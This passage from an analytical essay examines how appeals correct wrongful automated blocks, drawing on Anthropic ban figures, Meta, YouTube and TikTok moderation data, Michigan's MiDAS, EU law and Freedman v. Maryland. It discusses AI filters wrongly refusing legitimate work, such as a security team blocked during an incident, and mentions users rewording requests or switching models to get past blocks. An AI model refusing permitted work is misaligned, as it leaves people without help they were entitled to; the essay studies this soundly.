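A user without an exemption can report a wrongful block through "Send feedback". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, invites reports from people whose requests seem unrelated to the filtered subjects and from people whose legitimate work in those subjects is repeatedly blocked. It does not promise a decision on the blocked request, so sending feedback is closer to reporting a fault than to making an appeal.

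Members of the cyber program have had something closer to an appeal. The approval email from September linked to a form for escalating blocks they believed were wrong, and Anthropic committed to reviewing the specific block. Members first had to check that they were using the approved account and that their activity was within the scope of their approval. The email gave no time limit for the review. The program's current help page does not mention the form. It advises approved users who are still blocked to check that an administrator has assigned them access, that they are in the right workspace and that their work falls within their tier.

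These checks will resolve some complaints quickly, since a member in the wrong workspace is still subject to the ordinary filters. They will not help a member whose settings are correct but whose request the classifier got wrong. If only members can use the escalation form, the people who have already proved their identity also get the better remedy for individual mistakes. The unvetted engineer can reword his request, use a weaker model or send feedback.

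People can also fail the identity check itself, for instance because of a blurred photo or an expired document. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form to those who have used them up. These steps correct mistakes about documents but do not provide a review of the security work or of any block.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes figures on appeals against bans. The figures for late 2024 come from a February page (Anthropic, 2025), those for early 2025 from an August update (Anthropic, 2025), and those for late 2025 from Anthropic (2026). The rates in the table are calculated from the rounded totals. The appeal rate is the share of bans that users appealed, and the reversal rate is the share of those appeals that succeeded.

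| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |

Over the 18 months, Anthropic reversed about one ban in 770. The rates are approximate because some appeals concern bans from the previous half-year. The totals may not be fully comparable either, because Anthropic mentions bans for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries in the latest report, but mentioned only the Usage Policy in the two earlier ones.

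A low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that reviewers rarely recognise a mistake, and the figures fit both explanations. If 0.2% of the bans in late 2025 were wrongful, the 1,700 reversals would have corrected more than half of the 2,900 mistakes. If 2% were wrongful, they would have corrected about 6% of 29,000. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would need careful reviewers to examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

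If many of the bans hit spammers, honest users may also appeal far more often than the overall rate of about 4%. A spammer who loses one of a hundred accounts will usually open another instead of appealing. The published rates therefore can't replace the invented inputs in the threshold calculation, which requires the share of *wrongful* decisions that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer corrects.

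Some honest users may also struggle to appeal effectively. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post from April 2026, a member of a banned organisation describes guessing whether the cause was conversations about fertiliser, GPS satellites or some other agricultural topic. The organisation's administrators could not see its usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. They tried several channels and had received no reply when the post appeared. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a ban can cut people off from the records they would need to contest it.

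Anthropic's transparency pages give no count of reports or corrections for individual blocks. A separate overview, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), accompanies data that European law requires, but the reporting covers only certain features of Claude.ai. Users would probably appeal blocks at a lower rate than comparable users appeal bans, because a ban takes away a paid service and perhaps months of stored work, while a blocked user can often get an answer elsewhere in less time than it takes to complain.

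## What appeals and threshold changes show on large platforms

Anthropic publishes appeal figures for banned accounts but not for individual blocks. Large social media and video platforms publish much more, partly because EU law requires it. They report how many posts they remove, how many appeals they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also estimates how many posts it removes by mistake. YouTube deliberately made its systems remove content more readily in 2020, and Meta deliberately made its systems remove content less readily from 2025.

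### What a reversal rate leaves out

Like Anthropic's, the reversal rates that platforms publish cover only the decisions that people appealed. To estimate all wrongful removals, someone has to check a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

Since 2025, Meta has sampled removed posts and had people label each one as breaking its rules or not (*Precision*, 2025). Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta reports precision, the share of removals that were correct, as a range to allow for chance in the sampling. A range from 98% to 99% needs only about 2,300 randomly chosen posts, even if the platform removed many millions.

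Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company uses precision to estimate how many removals were wrongful. For each type of violation, it estimates precision and multiplies the share of mistakes by the number of removals, then adds up the results. The figures here are invented.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Share of the sample wrongly removed | Estimated wrongful removals |
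|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 200 million | 2% | 4 million |
| Violence and incitement | 5 million | 20% | 1 million |
| Both | 205 million | 2.4% | 5 million |

Nearly all of the removals are spam, so the overall error rate is close to the rate for spam. Applying that 2.4% to the posts removed for violence would give about 120,000 mistakes instead of a million. When Meta has too few samples for one type, it uses the precision of the next broader group, which can hide mistakes in the same way.

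The labellers sometimes make mistakes. They also apply Meta's own rules, so a removal under an unreasonable rule counts as correct. The measure does not yet cover every kind of removal.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's first worldwide results. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The two figures are consistent because Meta removed less than 1% of all posts.

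### How often users appeal and win

The table shows the appeal record for two kinds of decision. The worldwide 2025 figures for Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploaded videos against copyrighted material, come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The Facebook and Instagram figures cover the EU from January to June 2025. They come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and, for Instagram, its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025).

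| Decision | Number | Appeals | Reversals | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 | 12,840,608 | about 8.66 million | 0.5% | 67% | 0.35% |
| Facebook posts removed | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Instagram posts removed | 14,311,501 | 1,494,708 | 559,393 | 10.4% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Facebook accounts terminated | 108,743,431 | 3,802,328 | 861,537 | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |
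| Instagram accounts terminated | 43,748,025 | 11,892,100 | 4,594,613 | 27.2% | 39% | 10.5% |

The rates for Meta are approximate because some appeals and reversals concern decisions from the previous half-year. Across the EU, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appeals to platforms in two years, of which 30% succeeded.

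An uploader can win a Content ID dispute even when the claim was correct. The company that made the claim reviews the dispute first. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, the claim expires if the company doesn't respond within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes uploaders' wins to claimants who released the claim or didn't respond in time. Some claimants presumably let a correct claim go because it was worth too little to defend. Others rejected disputes they should have accepted, since uploaders who contested a rejection won 75% of the time in 2025.

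The low dispute rate also doesn't mean that Content ID is nearly always right. If 1% of its claims were wrong, the disputes that uploaders won would have corrected at most 35% of about 25 million mistakes. If 5% were wrong, they would have corrected at most 7% of about 125 million. No published random sample shows which error rate is closer to the truth.

TikTok publishes an accuracy rate, but it is hard to interpret. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, with an accuracy of 99.2%. For the second half, Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* reports 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automatic, and says that later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automatic ones. If those rates apply to all the removals they describe, wrongful removals rose from about 220,000 to at least 2.5 million. However, TikTok had begun to count removed comments,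 which may explain much of the increase. Social Media Today gives about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, again almost all automatic. The true number of mistakes would be higher if TikTok checked only the removals that users appealed and treated all the others as correct.

### Who appeals

Overall appeal rates conceal large differences between kinds of removal. These are some of the categories in Meta's figures for Facebook posts.

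| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Appeal rate | Reversal rate | Share of all removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 23.8% | 54% | 12.8% |

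Meta restored 2.5% of the posts it had removed under its cybersecurity rules and the same share under its hateful conduct rules. Few people appealed cybersecurity removals and 94% of them won, while many people appealed hateful conduct removals and most lost. Those who lost may have appealed because they felt strongly about a post, even though it broke the rules. People whose links Meta mistook for malware may have been unable to prove the links were safe, or may have just posted another link instead of appealing. Given the high success rate, the few who appealed probably had unusually clear cases, and many similar mistakes may have gone uncorrected. For an AI company, few complaints about cybersecurity blocks would therefore be poor evidence that its filter was working well.

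What people stand to lose also affects whether they appeal. Rightsholders leave the video up and take its advertising income in over 90% of Content ID claims, so uploaders who earn nothing from their videos lose very little. Uploaders disputed 0.5% of Content ID claims but 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form. The form also attracts more abuse, so some of this difference reflects worse decisions. Disputing a Content ID claim is also risky, because the claimant can respond by requesting removal, and an uploader who had lost only some advertising income may then lose the video.

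People seem to contest human decisions more often than automatic ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones. Rightsholders may use manual claims for harder cases, such as short clips in a review, so the comparison doesn't show that people object to human judgement itself.

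A large share of real people appeal when they lose something they value and know they have lost it, but many banned accounts have no honest owner to appeal. About 98% of the accounts Facebook terminated fell under "account integrity", a category that includes fake accounts, and only 2.7% of those bans were appealed. Excluding that category and fraud, the appeal rate was 40% on Facebook and 52% on Instagram. Instagram reversed about half of the appealed bans in this remaining group, restoring 1.67 million of 6.35 million accounts, more than a quarter.

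Users file far fewer appeals when a restriction is hard to notice. Platforms sometimes demote a post, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Demotion resembles an AI service's fallback to a weaker model, because the user still gets something and may not realise it is worse.

| Nudity and sexual activity | Restrictions | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, posts removed | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 |
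| Instagram, posts demoted | 1,849,505 | 489 | 258 |
| Facebook, posts demoted | 496,991 | 86,405 | 48,668 |

Instagram users appealed about one removal in five but only one demotion in 3,800. Reviewers agreed with just over half of the appeals against demotion on both platforms, so the appealed decisions were about equally doubtful. Yet appeals led Facebook to lift 10% of all its demotions for nudity and Instagram to lift only 0.01%. Part of the gap may come from how demotions are counted, because Instagram also demotes some posts only in the feed of the person who reported them, so their authors have little reason to appeal. But the size of the gap suggests that the platforms also differ in how clearly they tell people about a demotion or how easily people can contest it.

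Reversal rates also vary by language. Meta later reversed 23.1% of its automatic decisions on Facebook posts in Italian and 20.6% of those in Spanish, but only 6.0% in Romanian and 5.9% in Slovenian. The classifiers may be less accurate in Italian, or Italian speakers may appeal more often, in which case Slovenian speakers could face just as many mistakes but have fewer of them corrected. Meta calls this rate only an approximate sign of accuracy, because some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed.

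Even an appeal may not give the reviewer any new information. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta made it difficult for users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, some of the failed appeals in these tables were against wrongful removals, and the users had no way to explain why the removals were wrong.

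### What share of mistakes appeals correct

Meta's random samples and appeal figures give a rough estimate of the share of wrongful removals that appeals correct. If a tenth of the posts Facebook removed in the EU in early 2025 were mistakes, as its worldwide sample suggested for later that year, about 2.4 million removals were wrongful. Facebook restored 786,034 posts after appeals. Even if every restoration corrected a real mistake, appeals corrected only about a third of the wrongful removals. The same calculation for Instagram, assuming 13% of removals were wrong, gives 30%.

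On these assumptions, people whose posts Facebook wrongly removed were far more likely to appeal than those whose posts broke the rules. If reviewers also decided every appeal correctly, a third of the first group appealed, compared with about 7% of the second. Shavell's case for appeals depends on this kind of sorting, which seems to work reasonably well on Facebook even though appealing takes almost no effort and spammers can do it too.

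A third is also much more than the 3% in the earlier illustration of an appeal process. Meta decides complaints quickly, in a median of 0.9 hours. But even if its corrections were instant, they would remove only a third of the harm from wrongful blocks, so the blocking threshold would fall by about a third, compared with a fourteenfold reduction from the automatic second check in the same illustration.

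The estimate has a wide margin of error. It applies a worldwide error rate from one period to the EU in another, and the mistakes in Meta's sample may be concentrated in types of content that Europeans post less. It is still better evidence than a reversal rate alone, which would suggest that 65% of people who complain have no case and does not cover people who don't complain.

### Disputes outside the platforms

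EU users who lose an appeal, or who disagree with a decision to leave something up, can take the matter to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users. In the year from April 2025, it received more than 24,000 disputes and could consider about 12,400 of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
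| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Found for the user because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed, but these include many complaints about posts that platforms had left up. For removed posts alone, it disagreed in 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases. The centre only sees cases that someone cared enough to pursue, so the error rate across all removals could be far lower.

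Most users got a decision without a review. The centre asks the platform for the content and may find for the user if nothing arrives within 30 days. More than 5,000 people brought eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 the centre had been able to review fewer than 150 of those disputes. Platforms sometimes told it they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension. A decision takes 65 days on average and does not bind the platform.

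Very few refused appeals lead to a decision by an outside body. In the first half of 2025, Facebook refused about 4.4 million appeals over removed posts and terminated accounts and received 491 decisions from all such bodies, fewer than one for every 8,900 refusals. Of those decisions, 60% went against Facebook, and it implemented 32%. The Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok over the same six months, and the bodies decided 52% of the closed ones against the platform.

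The people who use these bodies aren't representative of users either. Belgium brought more eligible disputes to Appeals Centre Europe than Germany did, although Facebook has 8.1 million monthly users in Belgium and 32.9 million in Germany. This is probably because more Belgians have heard of the centre or belong to groups that bring disputes regularly, since platforms are unlikely to make several times as many mistakes per user in Belgium. The centre attributes its busiest month to the engagement of user groups.

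### YouTube removes more in 2020

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let automated systems remove more videos without human review. This came close to overblocking first and correcting later. YouTube warned uploaders that it would remove some videos that broke no rules. It mostly withheld the strikes that normally follow a removal, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. On subjects such as violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy to miss fewer violations.

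YouTube's published figures show what happened, rounded here.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeal rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |
| Share of removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The doubled reversal rate is good evidence that the additional removals were less accurate. However, the appeal rate barely changed. If uploaders whose content was wrongly removed had been much more likely to appeal than others, more mistakes should have raised that rate. Some of the additional removals may have affected people who were unlikely to appeal, such as children. More than 97% of removals were still never reviewed a second time. If 10% of the second quarter's removals were wrong, for example, the reinstatements corrected about 14% of the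 mistakes.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was giving more decisions back to people because machines were less precise. YouTube kept fast automatic removal, which had caught more than half of the removed videos before any user watched them, but restored human review for decisions that needed more judgement. In AI safeguard terms, it moved some decisions from appeal back to escalation.

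Increasing removals doesn't always raise the reversal rate. TikTok (2025) reported that appeals grew along with enforcement in the first half of 2025, while success rates stayed broadly stable. TikTok attributes the growth in some of its removals to better detection. A platform that catches more through better detection can avoid the fall in accuracy that YouTube saw when it let automated systems act on weaker evidence.

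### Meta removes less from 2025

In January 2025, Meta went in the other direction because it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It focused its automated removals on severe violations, required more confidence before its systems removed anything else, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the US, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. These are reductions in the number of mistakes, which falls when Meta removes less, even if its decisions are no more accurate. For example, a platform that goes from removing 100 posts with 10 mistakes to removing 50 with 5 has halved its mistakes without improving its precision. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown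 errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50% and that Meta found less of the content before a user reported it.

A higher threshold should normally do better than that, because it leaves up the posts with the weakest evidence against them, where mistakes are most common. The later fall of 75% is also larger than the reported fall in removals, which suggests that precision did improve in the US. Worldwide, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Facebook's precision had barely changed since the first measurement in 2025, while the share of Instagram's removals that were wrong had fallen from up to 13% to about 8%.

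Meta measures the other error by prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It says prevalence has stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that prevalence in this category rose in early 2025 from just over 0.06%, or about 6 in every 10,000 views. Prevalence was 0.19% to 0.20% by the third quarter, fell to between 0.15% and 0.16% at the end of the year, and rose to between 0.20% and 0.21%, or about 20 in every 10,000 views, by mid-2026.

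The higher thresholds may not have caused all of this. Meta attributes the rise in the third quarter of 2025 largely to new training and procedures for the people who label its samples, which would make the figures before and after hard to compare. It attributes the 2026 increase to world events, and prevalence also rose on Instagram then. But Meta also says that adjusting its detection technology lowered prevalence on Facebook in late 2025, so using less detection can presumably raise it.

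Critics read the same figures less favourably. Engadget accuses Meta of presenting the changes as a victory even though violent content, bullying and harassment had increased. Social Media Today argues that Meta is letting through harm that its systems could detect, and sarcastically implies that it is no coincidence the new approach pleased President Trump.

Judging the change by the threshold rule requires knowing how many harmful posts stayed up for each mistake Meta avoided, and how much harm they did. Meta's figures don't provide this, because it counted the early reduction in mistakes in US posts but measures prevalence in views. The critics are right that fewer mistakes don't prove an improvement, but they haven't shown that the trade was bad. For insults and mild nudity, where a miss is perhaps a few times as bad as a wrongful removal, a platform should need strong evidence before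 it removes anything.

Mistakes can also increase without a policy change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A review system staffed for normal volume would have had to handle that increase immediately.

### Meta's shift to AI enforcement

Since March 2026 Meta has been moving more of these decisions to advanced AI models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes one test in which the models found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Other systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and cut user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80%.

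A better model can reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals, which no threshold change can do. But because it removes more posts, the number of wrongful removals falls by less than the error rate. Suppose that people correctly remove 100 posts and that 10% of all their removals are wrong, which makes about 11 mistakes. If the new model correctly removes 200 posts and 4% of its removals are wrong, it makes about 8. The number of mistakes falls by about a quarter, although the error rate falls by 60%.

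Meta says it will switch to a model only after the model consistently outperforms the existing system in tests. Users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta has not promised the same for removed posts, so a model might decide both the removal and the appeal. If similar models make both decisions, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, as Yang and others found with AI judges.

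The same risk affects the measurements. Meta announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. In the following report, it credited large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, a kind of image that both fail to recognise will stay up and go uncounted. People would have to label part of the sample independently to rule this out.

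### From removed posts to refused prompts

Appeals on platforms work as well as they do partly because authors are likely to notice when a public post disappears, the post stays the same while a reviewer looks at it, and it usually still has value when it returns. In December 2025, a photographer in Czechia took a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude. Meta restored the picture in March 2026, when it was presumably still worth showing.

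Some posts are worth less by the time they are restored. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok acted against 17.7 million live sessions worldwide under its rules on earning money from streams and restored 3.8 million, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. Restoring a session afterwards may not recover any income or viewers the streamer lost during the broadcast.

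A refused prompt is closer to the live stream. The graduate student with the failing experiment wants an answer while she is at the bench, and she may have moved on to something else even if the refusal is reversed within Meta's 0.9 hours. Rewording the question is also easier than appealing. If the new wording gets through, she has corrected the mistake herself, but the operator may record one correct block and one harmless request. If she gives up, the operator records only the block. Either way, the appeal rate will understate the number of mistakes by more than it does on Facebook.

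Attackers also reword their requests after a block, so an operator that wanted to treat successful rewordings as a sign of wrongful blocks would need someone to read a sample of them. It would do better to sample the blocks directly, as Meta samples removals. A few thousand would be enough for a useful estimate, although the labels would be less reliable than Meta's. A labeller can usually tell from a picture whether it breaks a rule on nudity, but can't always tell from a question about a virus whether the person asking works in a laboratory.

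Social platforms and chatbots also differ in what happens after harmful content gets through. Strangers who see a harmful post can report it. Facebook users in the EU challenged 1.9 million decisions to leave a post up in the first half of 2025, and Facebook removed 190,252 posts as a result. Nobody is likely to report a dangerous chatbot answer, because often the only person who has seen it is the one who wanted it. A platform can also limit the damage from a post restored by mistake by taking it down again before many people see it, but an AI company can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. Its reviewers therefore need to be more careful about releasing a blocked request than Meta's reviewers need to be about restoring a photograph. Reversing blocks on weapons requests as readily as platforms reverse removals would be dangerous.

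## What a review must be like to make up for a wrongful block

In 2013, the US state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. The program automatically accused people and demanded repayment, and anyone it wrongly accused had to appeal. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the program had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

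Estimates of the total number of false accusations differ. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) gives a minimum that matches the reviewed cases alone. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. If each of them had one case, about 75% of all flagged cases were mistakes.

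Missing a fraud cost Michigan the benefits it had paid out, while an accused person could face a penalty of four times that amount. If a wrongful accusation was four times as bad as a miss, then under the threshold rule the program should have acted only on cases with at least an 80% chance of fraud.

The problem was already clear from the appeals. Earlier in 2016, Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state Auditor General, only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal. That reversal rate was close to the error rate the state later found in its own review, whereas on large platforms a high reversal rate may only mean that people with good cases are the ones who appeal.

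Michigan's process failed to make up for its mistakes because it lacked four things that any such review needs. The person must know about the block and the reason for it. The review must be fast enough to meet the person's need, the reviewer must judge the case afresh, and a successful appeal must restore what the person lost. In the threshold calculation, notice affects how many wrongful blocks reach a reviewer (*a*), and a fresh judgement affects how many of those the reviewer corrects (*c*). Speed and restoration determine how much of the loss remains (*d*).

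### Notice and reasons

The Auditor General found that many of the accused in Michigan never received a notice. Yet they had only 30 days to contest the accusation, after which the state could take money from their wages or tax refunds.

A notice without a usable reason helps only a little more. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who received a letter demanding more than $13,000. She had been eligible for her benefits and could not tell why the state thought otherwise. Lawyers for the accused later discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the program's fraud findings.

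The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommends in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that platforms tell people why they removed a post and whether a person or a machine decided. It also recommends that platforms let people add context that the first decision may have missed.

A notice that a biology filter blocked her question helps the graduate student with the failing virus experiment, but she still can't tell whether the filter misclassified the question or correctly applied a deliberate safety margin. If it misclassified the question, she should explain what she meant. If it applied a deliberate margin, she should apply for an exemption.

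Detailed reasons for a block also help attackers find the boundary of what is allowed, which was Anthropic's argument for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. An operator can limit this risk by naming the rule and the available remedy without revealing the score or the words that raised it. An attacker would learn little from this, because he already knows he asked about a pathogen.

### What European law requires

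The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these conditions legal duties, but which ones apply depends on the type of service. The table is based on the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022).

| Duty | Services that have it |
|---|---|
| Give reasons for each restriction, say whether automation played a part, and explain how to contest it | Hosting services, which store information for users |
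| Accept free complaints for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public |
| Give users access to an outside dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days but can't bind the platform | Online platforms |
| Assess and reduce risks to society every year, including risks to freedom of expression and information | Very large platforms and search engines |

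On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

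It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports that the designation largely does not cover conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

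The designation does not clearly entitle a ChatGPT user to reasons for a refusal either, because the duty to give reasons falls on hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries, but they acknowledge that legal scholars disagree. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT as well as search. It tells users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through a complaint system, but does not specify whether these include refused prompts.

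Other AI services have different duties. Anthropic reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai. An assistant built into a large social network may come under the network's obligations. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* thought the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

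Even a service with all of these duties might not owe them when it refuses a prompt. The duty to give reasons applies when a service restricts someone because the information they provided is illegal or breaks the service's terms. That covers closing an account for misuse, but it may not cover a block in the safety margin, since Anthropic tells users that running into a block is not by itself a violation. A company could therefore owe no explanation for the harmless requests it blocks on purpose.

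The annual risk assessment may be more useful. From January, OpenAI must consider how its moderation systems affect freedom of expression and information, and pay for an independent audit. Vetted researchers can also request data on these risks. They might use the data to check a random sample of refusals for mistakes, but the student would still have nobody to hear her own case.

### Speed relative to the need

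In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

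An appeal answered the next morning would have been useless to this team. The value of a correction depends on how quickly the user's need fades, which half-lives can illustrate. If an answer loses half its value every *h* hours, then after a delay of *t* hours the share that remains is

2^(−*t*/*h*),

and *d* is one minus that share. The half-lives in this table are invented.

| User | Answer loses half its value in | Value left after 1 hour | After 2 days | After 6 months |
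|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team during an attack | 2 hours | 71% | none | none |
| Student with a failing experiment | 2 days | 99% | 50% | none |
| Cinema waiting to show a film | 2 months | 100% | 98% | 13% |

Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier of verification would suit the cinema, partly suit the student and be too slow for the security team. An operator that wants to rely on appeals therefore needs to know what its blocked users are doing, and should set the time limit for the most urgent of them. It cannot tell much from the average wait about whether reviews come soon enough for those users.

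An automatic second check is fast enough for everyone in the table, but it might not have helped Hugging Face, because the text contained real attack commands and may not have shown that a defender had sent them. Only an exemption granted before the attack would have been both fast and well informed.

The published accounts do not establish how long the refusals delayed the response. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from the security group Cisco Talos, writes that changing models caused a delay but does not say how long it was. Hugging Face does not give a length either, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The case shows that a wrongful block can hit defenders at the worst moment, but not that the block made the damage worse.

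### A short hold and a prompt decision

American courts faced a similar problem with film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema operator had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland accepted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

The Court allowed states to screen films in advance but objected to what happened after the board refused one. The board had no deadline, the exhibitor had to start the court case himself, and nobody could show the film until he won. In the only reported case with a known duration, the first court decision took four months and the final one six. The Court observed that the best time to show a film might have passed by then.

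The Court also considered who would appeal. A cinema has little at stake in any one film, and a distributor can show the film in most of the country without going to court. If the procedure is slow or expensive, both will tend to give up, and the board's decision becomes final in practice. This happened in a system whose first layer was unreliable, as Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case.

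The Court therefore required three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film lacks constitutional protection. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and any hold before a judge rules must be as brief as possible. The judge must then decide promptly. The Court insisted on a judge because a censor, whose job is to censor, may be less sensitive to free expression.

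In AI safeguard terms, the Court replaced an appeal with something close to escalation. The censor must bring every film he wants to keep off the screen to a second decision-maker, so the exhibitor no longer has to do anything. That raises *a* to 100% for lasting blocks, and the deadlines keep *d* low.

The analogy with a private AI service fails in several ways. The constitutional right to free speech restricts governments, so a company doesn't violate it by refusing a prompt. The exhibitor risked a criminal conviction, but a user who is refused can try another service. The board could judge a film by watching it, but an operator often can't judge a question about a virus without knowing who is asking. A state can stop a harmful film after its first showing, while nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has copied.

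The burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to transfer. If an operator had to show that a request was more likely harmful than not, it could block only requests with more than a 50% chance of harm. Under the threshold rule, that cutoff is right only when a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad. In the invented example where 99% of blocks were wrongful, almost none of the blocks would be allowed. Anyone who accepts that a single miss could help cause a catastrophe has to reject this part of the decision for the most dangerous requests.

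The other two safeguards depend less on constitutional law. They matter because people with little at stake won't fight a slow procedure, and this is at least as true of a refused prompt as of a film. An operator could promise that no provisional block will last more than a few minutes without a second decision. If the time runs out, it could release mildly suspicious requests and refuse the most dangerous ones. Every block would then need a second check, which is practical for a model but not for human reviewers.

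### A fresh judgement

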